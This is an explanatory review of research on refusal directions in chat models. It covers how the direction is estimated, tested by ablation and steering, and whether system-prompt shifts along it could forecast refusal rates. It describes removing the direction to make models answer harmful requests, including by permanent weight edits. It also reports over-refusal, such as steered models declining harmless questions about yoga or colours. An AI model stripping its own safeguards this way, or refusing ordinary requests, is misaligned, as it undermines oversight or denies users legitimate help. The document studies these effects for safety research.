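# Refusal directions in language models and predicting the effect of system prompts

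## What a refusal direction is and why it might forecast a system prompt's effect

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's activation space along which the model becomes more likely to decline requests. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes as it turns input text into output text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one direction of this kind. If a deployer's system prompt shifts a model's activations along this direction, measuring the shift before collecting any answers might help predict how the prompt will change the model's refusals.

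Those instructions make up the system prompt, the text that whoever deploys a model places before the user's message. It may set a role, a tone, an output format, or rules about what to decline. One model can run under a huge number of system prompts. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) reports that Character.AI users have created more than 2.7 million personalized chatbots, and *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) started from a list of 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT. A developer can test only a handful of system prompts carefully, so the rest go into use with little or no testing.

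System prompts affect refusals. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a system prompt that asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. Safety improved in all three models, but the effect on 100 benign but sensitive questions differed from model to model. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) held the users' requests fixed and compared eight families of system prompt, at three levels of explicitness, across 13 models. Models refused in 20.8% of answers when the prompt told them to prioritize refusing, and in 15.5% under the other families. The gap is probably modest because most of the test items concerned conflicting instructions rather than harm.

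A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked. If the request was harmless, it is a false refusal, which many papers call over-refusal. The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines, and it means little unless harmful and harmless requests are counted separately. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore reports the rate of refusals on benign prompts alongside the rate of unsafe answers to toxic ones. Some answers are harder to classify, such as asking what the user means or offering a safer alternative. Gupta and Tanwisuth count both as non-refusals, but note that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal.

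The usual way to learn what a system prompt does is behavioral sampling, in which the model answers a set of test requests with the prompt in place and a person or a second model judges the answers. This observes the behavior itself, which no internal measurement does, but it requires generating many answers for every prompt. The judging is also less reliable than it looks. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, an automated judge sorted answers into six types, and a human rater who checked 105 of its labels agreed with 72 of them.

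### From text to activations

To process text, a language model first needs it split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information to each token from the tokens before it, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately.

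Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token $i$ on entry to layer $l$, the layer does this:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

At any depth, a token's vector equals its original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that layers read from and write to, where what one layer writes stays unless a later layer removes it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, adds a token to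 the text, and repeats.

The attention step carries information forward, which is how a system prompt at the start of the text can alter the activations at every token that follows. Chat models wrap the user's message in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens after the message to mark where the answer begins. Arditi and colleagues read activations at those closing tokens, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet started its reply.

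### Directions and projections

An activation has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but an example with two is enough to show the arithmetic.

Take an activation $a = (3, 4)$, which one can picture as a point three steps to the right and four steps up. A direction is an arrow from the origin, and by convention it has length 1, so that only the way it points matters. The arrow $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ qualifies, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. The projection of the activation onto the direction measures how far along the arrow the point lies. To get it, multiply matching entries and add up the results (the dot product):

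$$a \cdot \hat{r} = 3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$$

Now suppose that a system prompt moves the activation to $(4.2, 5.6)$. The projection rises to 7. A different system prompt might move the activation to $(-1, 7)$. This move is longer, 5 units instead of 2, but the projection stays at 5 because the move is at right angles to the arrow. Only the part of a move that lies along the arrow's line changes the projection, and it lowers the projection if it points in the opposite direction to the arrow.

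Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted the layers' weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no special reason for individual coordinates to be meaningful, and if a concept lies along a line at all, it may lie along any line. This is why researchers measure along a direction, which can combine many coordinates, instead of reading a single coordinate.

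### Concepts as linear directions

A projection onto a direction is informative about refusal only if the model represents something relevant to refusal along that direction. The general idea that models represent things this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form most researchers now use, in which networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. They also argued that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to sliders, where each input sets thousands of them and the activation is the resulting point.

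The idea grew out of arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". This early evidence was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in a first test but under 30% in a larger one.

Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version looks false, since language models represent the days of the week around a circle, for example. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, because its defenders can treat any nonlinear feature as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers make the claim about one feature at a time, for a stated model, layer and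 set of inputs. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, the result depended on how researchers defined the feature. Simple linear classifiers reading the model's activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but accuracy reached 99% when the classifiers had to tell "my stone" from "your stone".

The general hypothesis gives some reason to expect a refusal direction, but it doesn't guarantee that a given model has one. Researchers have to test for it experimentally, and a result for one model, layer and set of requests may not hold for others.

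### The four claims behind a forecast

To get from "models may represent concepts as directions" to "this untested system prompt will raise refusals by so much" takes four separate claims:

1. The model's refusals depend on where its activations lie along some direction.
2. System prompts move the activations along that direction.
3. This movement causes the change in refusals.
4. The size of the movement predicts the size of the change, including for system prompts that nobody has tested.

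Each of these claims can be false even if all the earlier ones are true, but evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the next.

Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates finding a feature in a model's activations with showing that the model uses that feature to produce its output. A classifier might separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly along a direction that plays no part in refusing. To test whether refusal depends on a direction, researchers remove the activations' component along it (ablation) or add a multiple of it (steering), and see whether refusals change. Arditi and colleagues' direction passed both tests, though later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), disputes that one direction fully accounts for refusal.

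Even if refusal depends on the direction, system prompts might act through some other part of the model. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared activations with and without a system prompt, using a similarity index that equals 1 when the two sets have the same overall geometry. Prompts that assigned a persona lowered the index below 0.95 in 50.3% of layers, while safety prompts did so in only 7.3%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the activations at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode safety instructions without acting on them deeply.

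This is weaker evidence against a refusal-direction forecast than it first appears. Their 100 test questions were general, so a safety prompt had little to act on. A small shift along the refusal direction could also affect refusal a great deal while barely changing the overall geometry. Their index also has no sign. An instruction telling the model it has no restrictions changed the same layers by nearly the same amounts as restrictive instructions did (a correlation of 0.997), and they took this to mean that both use identical pathways. But two prompts that pushed in opposite directions along one line could produce the same pattern, and a projection onto that line would distinguish them.

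Movement along the direction might also accompany a change in refusals without causing it. A prompt that says to be careful could shift the projection and separately make the model more likely to decline. If the two changed together across prompts, a forecast might work on prompts similar to those already tried, but it could not be relied on for a prompt that affected only one of them. Telling the cases apart requires cancelling the movement while leaving the system prompt in place, then checking whether the refusal rate returns to what it was without the prompt.

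A refusal direction can causally affect refusals and still be a poor predictor of how much a system prompt changes the refusal rate. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions to the activations generally raised refusal rates, but by much more in Llama models than in Gemma models. One would therefore at least have to learn the relationship between projection and refusal rate separately for each model. That relationship probably also varies within a model, because a system prompt cannot add many refusals where the model already refuses nearly everything.

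Some published figures could be mistaken for evidence of this last step. Usama and Chang report a correlation of 0.761 between how deeply system prompts change a model's activations and how much its outputs vary. Each data point is a model, so the correlation doesn't show whether, within a single model, the prompt that moves activations furthest also changes behavior most. Karny and colleagues come closer to a forecasting tool. They project the activation at a system prompt's final token onto directions for traits such as empathy and toxicity, and show the scores to people designing chatbots. But they checked the scores against the trait level requested in each prompt, on a scale of 1 to 5, not against the trait in the chatbot's answers. The fit ranged from strong for several traits ($R^2$ between 0.73 and 0.90) to weak for hallucination (0.34). They also noticed that shorter prompts got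 scores of larger magnitude even when the content was equivalent, so scores for prompts of different lengths may not be comparable.

### Predicting which requests, and predicting how many

"Predicting refusals" can mean predicting which requests a model will refuse under a single system prompt. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, set up a task of this kind. A model says whether it would refuse a request, then receives the same request in a fresh context, where the experimenter records what it does. "Predicting refusals" can also mean predicting how the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests will differ between system prompts, which is what a deployer needs when choosing among untested prompts.

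Made-up numbers show how far apart they can be. Suppose a model behaves like this on the same requests under two system prompts:

| System prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| B | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. With $H$ for the refusal rate on harmful requests, $F$ for the rate on harmless ones, and $z$ for the function that turns a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve,

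$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Discriminability, $d'$, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests. The criterion, $c$, is how strong the signal must be before the model refuses, so lowering it increases refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. Prompt B lowers $c$ and leaves $d'$ unchanged. A score that ranks requests by how harmful they look could predict individual refusals equally well under prompts A and B, yet forecast no difference between the prompts. Conversely, someone could correctly forecast that B raises the refusal rates for safe and unsafe requests by 15 percentage points each without identifying any request that the model will newly refuse.

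Real system prompts seem to behave like A and B. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the average criterion fell from 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering to 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. Discriminability varied much less between prompt families. Most pairwise differences were not significant, and their direction changed from model to model. They tested three of the models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the individual values for those models are rough. Still, a prompt-level forecast mainly has to predict a general shift in willingness to refuse, and a refusal direction's ability to sort requests is no evidence that it can predict this shift.

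*COSMIC* (2025), a paper on finding refusal directions, includes an extreme case in which a system prompt ordered the model to give the same one-line refusal to every request. The model then declined to name the three primary colors. Individual refusals are trivial to predict under a prompt like that because the model always refuses, while the refusal rate on harmless requests rises about as much as it can.

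If researchers pool every pairing of request and system prompt and report a single accuracy, that accuracy may mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless requests. A method can then score well even if it cannot tell which of two system prompts leads to more refusals. To test whether a method predicts a system prompt's effect, researchers have to use the same requests with every system prompt, compute a refusal rate for each prompt, and treat each system prompt, rather than each request, as a data point.

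## How a refusal direction is found and tested

To measure how far a system prompt moves a model along a refusal direction, researchers first need to find that direction. Many later studies use the method of Arditi and colleagues or a close variant. Arditi and colleagues found a separate direction for each of 13 open chat models. The models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and covered five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and two kinds of safety training.

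### Averaging and subtracting

The raw material is small. Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful instructions, drawn from public safety benchmarks, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of tasks such as describing two benefits of going to college. They recorded the activation at every layer and at each template token that follows the instruction. Then, separately for each layer $l$ and token position $i$, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

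$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

The difference in means is the vector $r$ from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average activation on harmful ones. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$, and the projection of any activation $x$ onto this direction is $\hat{r} \cdot x$.

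Subtracting cancels what the two sets have in common, so topic and length mostly drop out if they vary in the same way within both. Any average difference between the sets remains, whether or not it relates to refusal. To limit such differences, *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) pairs 588 harmful spoken requests with matched benign ones. The two sets still differ in form, because the benign requests follow templates while the harmful ones are natural commands.

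Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate vector. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five closing tokens, so researchers must choose among 160 candidates.

### The first-token refusal score

Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by intervening with each one and seeing how refusals changed. They used a validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions that they had kept out of the averages. Generating a full answer for every candidate and every instruction would have meant more than 10,000 answers for Llama-3 8B alone, so they wanted a method that took less compute.

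Their shortcut relies on the fact that chat models tend to open refusals with the same few words. For each model family they listed the tokens that usually begin a refusal. For Gemma, the list has a single entry, the "I" of "I cannot". The model computes a probability for every possible next token anyway, so one can read off how likely a refusal opening is without generating anything. If $P$ is the total probability of the tokens on the list, the first-token refusal score is its log-odds:

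$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

A score of 0 means that a refusal opening is as likely as not. The logarithm spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near 0 and 1. For example, when $P$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the score rises from 2.2 to 6.9.

The score measures how an answer is likely to begin, and "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help". It works only if a model starts its refusals in regular ways and the list of refusal tokens matches them. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method beyond English and needed a separate list for every language. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are even harder to score. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that stock refusal phrases are a less reliable sign of refusal in one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.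 A score based on the first token is probably less reliable still, since that token may begin the working rather than the answer. System prompts create a similar problem, since an instruction to greet the user by name would change the first token of every reply but might not change what the model refuses.

### Choosing one candidate

Arditi and colleagues averaged the first-token score for each candidate direction over the harmful validation instructions with the direction removed, and over the harmless ones with it added. They kept the candidate whose removal lowered the score most, among those that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the average score on harmless instructions above 0. Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. The direction also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where it might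 only make the word "I" less likely.

The best layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. In nine of the 13 models, the best position was the last token before the answer. A projection therefore depends on the layer and position chosen for that model.

Selecting a direction by intervention is stricter than picking the one that best separates harmful from harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports the model's behavior instead of its mechanism, and gives as its main reason that its internal measure was fitted only by correlation.

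### The two causal tests

As a formula, ablation is:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

The activation $(-1, 7)$ from the earlier example has a projection of 5 onto $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. Ablation subtracts $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which leaves $(-4, 3)$, whose projection is 0. Arditi and colleagues applied ablation at every layer and every token so that no later layer could add the component back.

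Addition, their form of steering, shifts the activation by the whole difference vector:

$$x' = x + r$$

Here they intervened only at the layer $r$ came from, but again at every token. Because $r$ keeps its length, the shift moves a typical harmless activation to about where a typical harmful one would be.

In the ablation test, each model received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that had not contributed to the averages or the selection. This time the models wrote full answers of up to 512 tokens. They refused nearly all the requests without intervention, and ablating the direction lowered their refusal rates. Llama-3 8B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of its answers that a separate safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

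They reported both numbers because each misses some cases. The refusal count includes any answer that contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". One ablated model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Another opened with a refusal phrase and then complied.

The addition test used 100 harmless Alpaca instructions that the models normally answer. With the vector added, the models refused these too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

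Under ablation, Llama-3 8B could still write out a standard refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, which suggests that ablation does more than block the usual refusal phrases. Ablation also did little damage to the models' general abilities. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average, except on TruthfulQA, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, so Arditi and colleagues suspect that its content is close to what the models would refuse.

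They also showed that anyone who can edit a model's weights can make the removal permanent, and took this as a sign that current safety training is brittle.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary for refusal, because models mostly stop refusing harmful requests when they can no longer represent anything along it. They also conclude that it is sufficient, because adding it makes models refuse even harmless requests.

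A direction that merely correlates with refusal should fail both tests. Suppose the harmful training instructions mentioned computers more often than the harmless ones. A "computers" direction would then help tell the two sets apart, and activations on refused requests would tend to lie further along it. But removing it would leave the model refusing as before, and adding it to the yoga question might at most make the answer mention computers more. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found a real case in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They trained a linear classifier that detected harmful prompts well from activations, but amplifying the classifier's direction did not control refusal, while the difference in means did.

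Arditi and colleagues picked each direction because it passed the same two tests on validation data, so some effect was to be expected in the main experiments. Those experiments add evidence that the effect carries over to new requests and appears in complete answers as well as in the first token.

"Sufficient" also covers a wide range of strengths, because it requires only that adding the direction give an average first-token score above 0. On the validation data, the average was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, where a refusal opening is all but certain, and 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, where the probability of one is about 53%.

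More important for forecasting, neither test closely resembles the effect of a system prompt. Ablation sets the projection onto the refusal direction to zero everywhere, and addition shifts the activation at every token by the full difference between the harmful and harmless averages. A system prompt may well cause a much smaller and less uniform shift, and a model could respond strongly to these two extremes but barely change for shifts between them. For Llama-2 models, the effect of removing the direction depended heavily on whether the default system prompt was present.

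### Three estimates that share a name

So far, "refusal direction" has meant the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average activation on harmless ones. Researchers also use the name for at least two other estimates, which can point in a different direction from this one.

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used only harmful requests in *ALTSTEER*, a method for steering models toward safe and constructive answers. They subtracted the mean activation on harmful requests the model answers from the mean on those it refuses. They argue that because every request is harmful, the difference should contain less about harmful content and more about refusing. However, well-trained models answer few harmful requests, which leaves little data for one of the two means. Llama-3 8B, at a refusal rate of 95%, would answer only about five in every hundred. Those few may also be unusual, for instance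 milder or more indirectly worded than the rest.

Another approach starts from how often the model refuses. One samples several answers to each request, records the fraction that are refusals, and fits a linear classifier that predicts this fraction from the activation:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. The points where the classifier predicts 50% form a flat boundary, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. Scaled to length 1, $w$ serves as the refusal direction. This estimate uses the model's actual behavior, including the borderline cases that a comparison of two averages discards. But, as with Bosco and Srinivasan's harm detector, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee control over refusals, so $w$ needs the same causal tests as any other candidate.

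A made-up model with two-number activations shows what can go wrong. The first number records how harmful the request seems and the second how inclined the model is to refuse. Only the second affects behavior, and the model refuses whenever it exceeds 1.5. Average activations are as follows:

- harmless requests, which the model answers: $(0, 0)$
- harmful requests that it refuses: $(4, 3)$
- harmful requests that it answers anyway: $(4, 0)$

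If the harmful training set contains only refused requests, the harmful-minus-harmless difference is $(4, 3)$, or $(0.8, 0.6)$ at length 1, which is more harmfulness than refusal. Among harmful requests only, the refused-minus-answered difference is $(0, 3)$, or $(0, 1)$ at length 1, which is refusal alone. A classifier could learn either direction, because it cannot distinguish harmfulness from refusal without harmful requests that the model answers.

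The mixed direction passes both causal tests. Ablating it takes a refused request from $(4, 3)$ to $(0, 0)$, and the model answers. Adding it takes a harmless request from $(0, 0)$ to $(4, 3)$, and the model refuses. Passing the tests shows that at least part of a direction controls refusal, but not that all of it does.

The impurity does little harm until someone tries to use the direction for a forecast. Suppose system prompt C makes every request seem more dangerous without making the model any readier to refuse, while system prompt D makes it readier to refuse:

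| System prompt | Shift in activation | Projection of the shift, harmful minus harmless | Projection of the shift, refused minus answered | More refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | $(2, 0)$ | 1.6 | 0 | No |
| D | $(0, 2)$ | 1.2 | 2.0 | Yes |

C seems to have a larger effect than D along the harmful-minus-harmless direction, but only D changes any answers. The separation would rarely be this clean in a real model, which doesn't have two labeled coordinates and where harmfulness probably affects refusal. Still, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal have different directions in real models, and a forecast that uses a direction mixing them could fail in this way.

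### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues say they don't know what their directions mean. They use "refusal direction" as a functional description, and say the directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma-2-9B which suggests that the harmful-minus-harmless direction at least partly represents harm. The researchers added this direction when asking the model questions about itself that it already refused, such as what its system prompt contains. The model still refused, but content-safety terms rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size left the rate between 1.13 and 2.16. If the direction represented only the decision to refuse, adding it should not have introduced talk of harmful content into these refusals.

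Arditi and colleagues also took the direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse. They compared the direction with the base models' activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They inferred that the direction exists before safety training, and that models learn to use it for refusal during that training.

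In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that post-training builds most of the refusal direction from scratch. He studied OLMo-3, whose developers also published its intermediate training stages. He estimated one direction in the base model and another in the finished chat model, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between them. That is about twice what he would expect from unrelated directions with similar statistics, and it is too stable across samples to be noise.

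The two findings can be reconciled because they come from different measurements and different models. Arditi and colleagues measured base-model activations along the chat model's refusal direction, while Reblitz-Richardson compared two separately estimated directions. In a base model, harmful and harmless requests could differ along the chat model's direction even if most of the difference between them lay in other directions. It remains unclear how much of a typical refusal direction comes from a representation of harm already present in the base model and how much is specific to refusing.

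*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* proposes a rough mechanism in which early and middle layers determine from the text whether to refuse. Middle layers represent the result along the refusal direction, and later layers produce refusal text if that signal is strong enough. The researchers measured refusal by the projection onto this direction at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2b, at the last token of the template, and looked for earlier features that increase it. The model normally answers a question about running a lab experiment on a new bacterium. When the researchers strengthened a feature related to infectious disease, the model refused and warned about a potentially dangerous pathogen.

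They tried only three handwritten prompts, all chosen to be borderline, and they describe the first and last stages of the mechanism as poorly understood. Still, their account suggests that a system prompt could act by changing how the early layers process a request, and so what the middle layers write along the direction. They also suspect that the projection is already saturated on requests the model refuses. If so, it would be of little use for predicting a safety prompt's effect on plainly harmful requests, and more useful for borderline ones.

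### How well the result has held up

The broadest replication, by Wang and colleagues, machine-translated the English instructions into 13 other languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. Ablating a direction estimated from English alone made the models answer far more harmful requests in all 14 languages. Ablating directions estimated from German, Chinese and Thai did the same, and the rate of answering was near or above 90% in most cases. Adding a direction instead brought the rate close to zero in most languages.

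Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1 8B answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, against 1.9% in English, so there was little refusal to remove. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2 9B lowered its rate of answering in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, while the rate in most other languages fell to 0%. Wang and colleagues found that directions from different languages are roughly parallel, but that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated in the other languages they examined than in English. Harmful requests that the model did not refuse tended to lie between the two groups. This suggests that position along a shared direction is related to whether the model refuses, which is mildly encouraging for a forecast.

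The result also extends to models that aren't ordinary transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan studied a hybrid model, the recurrent model RWKV-6, and Falcon-Mamba, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. They found a rotation that aligns one model's activation space with another's, used it to transfer the refusal direction, and removed that direction in the second model. The second model then answered harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, while removing a random direction had a far smaller effect. The evidence was weaker for RWKV-6. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, also found a working direction in three models that send each token through a few specialized subnetworks, though they tested it by subtracting the vector, not by ablation.

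Bosco and Srinivasan found that in two ordinary transformers, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a direction estimated from a layer's attention output, before it is added to the residual stream, gave control over refusals, but a direction estimated from the residual stream did not. This seems to conflict with the original work by Arditi and colleagues, who estimated all 13 of their directions from the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan chose layers by how well harm could be detected there, while Arditi and colleagues chose them by trying the interventions. Bosco and Srinivasan also judged success on prompts designed to get around refusals. Either difference might explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, a projection read from the residual stream should come with evidence that the direction works in that particular model.

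How much refusal depends on the direction also varies more than the first paper would lead one to expect. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) covers models that pass the text through the same layers several times. In two of its three models, most refusals survived ablation:

| Model | Study | Refusal rate before ablation | Refusal rate after ablation |
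|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Arditi and colleagues | 95% | 1% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Reblitz-Richardson | 25% | 0% |
| Ouro-1.4B | *Running Fewer Loops* | 95% | 13% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | *Running Fewer Loops* | 98% | 75% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | *Running Fewer Loops* | 95% | 89% |

The studies used different requests and different ways of counting refusals, so small differences between rows mean little. But the researchers concluded that refusal in the looped models depends on this one direction, which is hard to accept for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking because it still refused 89% of harmful requests without it. Their estimate of the direction may have been poor, or refusal in that model may depend on several directions, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* argues for other models. The ablation result alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

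All of these experiments require access to a model's activations, so they use open models, mostly small ones. Arditi and colleagues warned in 2024 that their findings might not apply to larger or proprietary systems, and none of the replications described here tests such a system.

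## How safety instructions shift activations and refusals

Arditi and colleagues edited activations while the model ran, whereas a system prompt changes them through the model's ordinary processing of text. That change might lie along a refusal direction or some other direction. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct study of these changes. It examined safety prompts, which are system prompts that tell a model to avoid harmful answers.

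A safety prompt might work by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Or the model might already recognize harm well enough but often answer anyway, and the prompt makes it more likely to refuse. Better recognition of harm should increase refusals of harmful requests without affecting harmless ones, while a greater tendency to refuse should increase refusals of both.

### What the prompts did to refusals

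Zheng and colleagues built a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions meant to differ in little except harm. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions around the same verb, such as how to capture a person against their will and how to capture precious moments with a camera. They dropped pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, checked the rest by hand, and matched the lengths (14.0 tokens on average for harmful questions and 13.8 for harmless ones).

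Eight chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered every question 20 times with no system prompt and 20 times under each of three safety prompts. The safety prompts were the official Llama-2 prompt, the official Mistral prompt, and the first two sentences of the Llama-2 prompt. Each model gave 2,000 answers to harmful questions and 2,000 to harmless ones in each condition.

Their main table counts questions, and a harmful question counts as answered if the model complied in at least one of its 20 attempts. Their appendix also gives the number of individual answers, which can look quite different:

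| Model and measure | No prompt | Llama-2 prompt | Mistral prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1: harmful questions answered at least once | 65% | 20% | 31% | 55% |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1: share of all answers to harmful questions that complied | 52.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-Chat: harmless questions refused at least once | 4% | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| Llama-2-Chat: share of all answers to harmless questions that refused | 2.7% | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

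The short prompt more than halved Mistral-Instruct v0.1's compliance rate when measured by answers, but barely helped when measured by questions. Anyone forecasting a refusal rate therefore has to specify which measure they mean. The answer-level rate applies to a user who asks once, while a user who keeps asking the same question gets closer to the question-level rate.

Llama-2-Chat never complied with a harmful question, with or without a safety prompt, so the prompts could not reduce harmful compliance. Each of them increased false refusals. Code Llama, the other model whose developers had documented extensive safety training, showed much the same pattern, with false refusals rising from 6% of questions to between 15% and 21%.

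For harmless questions, the researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for stock refusal phrases. For harmful ones, they counted every answer that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated as safe as a refusal. A useless but safe reply from a model that misread a harmful question would therefore count as a refusal. Phrase searches can also be very inaccurate for some models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini when searching for refusal openings, but 20.9% when judges considered the whole answer, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

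### What the prompts did to activations

Zheng and colleagues recorded one activation for each input, at the last layer and the last token before the answer. Each activation has thousands of numbers, so they plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They used each activation's projections onto the top two directions as its coordinates. Each model's plot showed eight groups of points, one for each combination of the two kinds of question and four prompt conditions.

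Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even with no system prompt, and a straight line could divide them. Safety prompts didn't noticeably move the groups further apart. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that the prompts help models recognize harm.

Zheng and colleagues then colored each point by the share of its 20 answers that were refusals, and estimated the refusal direction by fitting a logistic regression to these shares instead of taking a difference in means. Within each model, the safety prompts moved activations in similar directions, usually with a nonzero component along the refusal direction. This component was most visible for harmful questions. They concluded from these shifts and the rise in false refusals that safety prompts make models more likely to refuse.

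A nonzero component along the refusal direction is a modest finding, because any arrow on a flat plot has some component along a given line unless the two are exactly at right angles. The result doesn't show that most of the movement lies along the refusal direction, or that every request moves by the same amount. *The Safety Operator* (2026) goes beyond this result when it credits Zheng and colleagues with observing that safety prompts "uniformly shift" harmful and harmless queries along a refusal direction.

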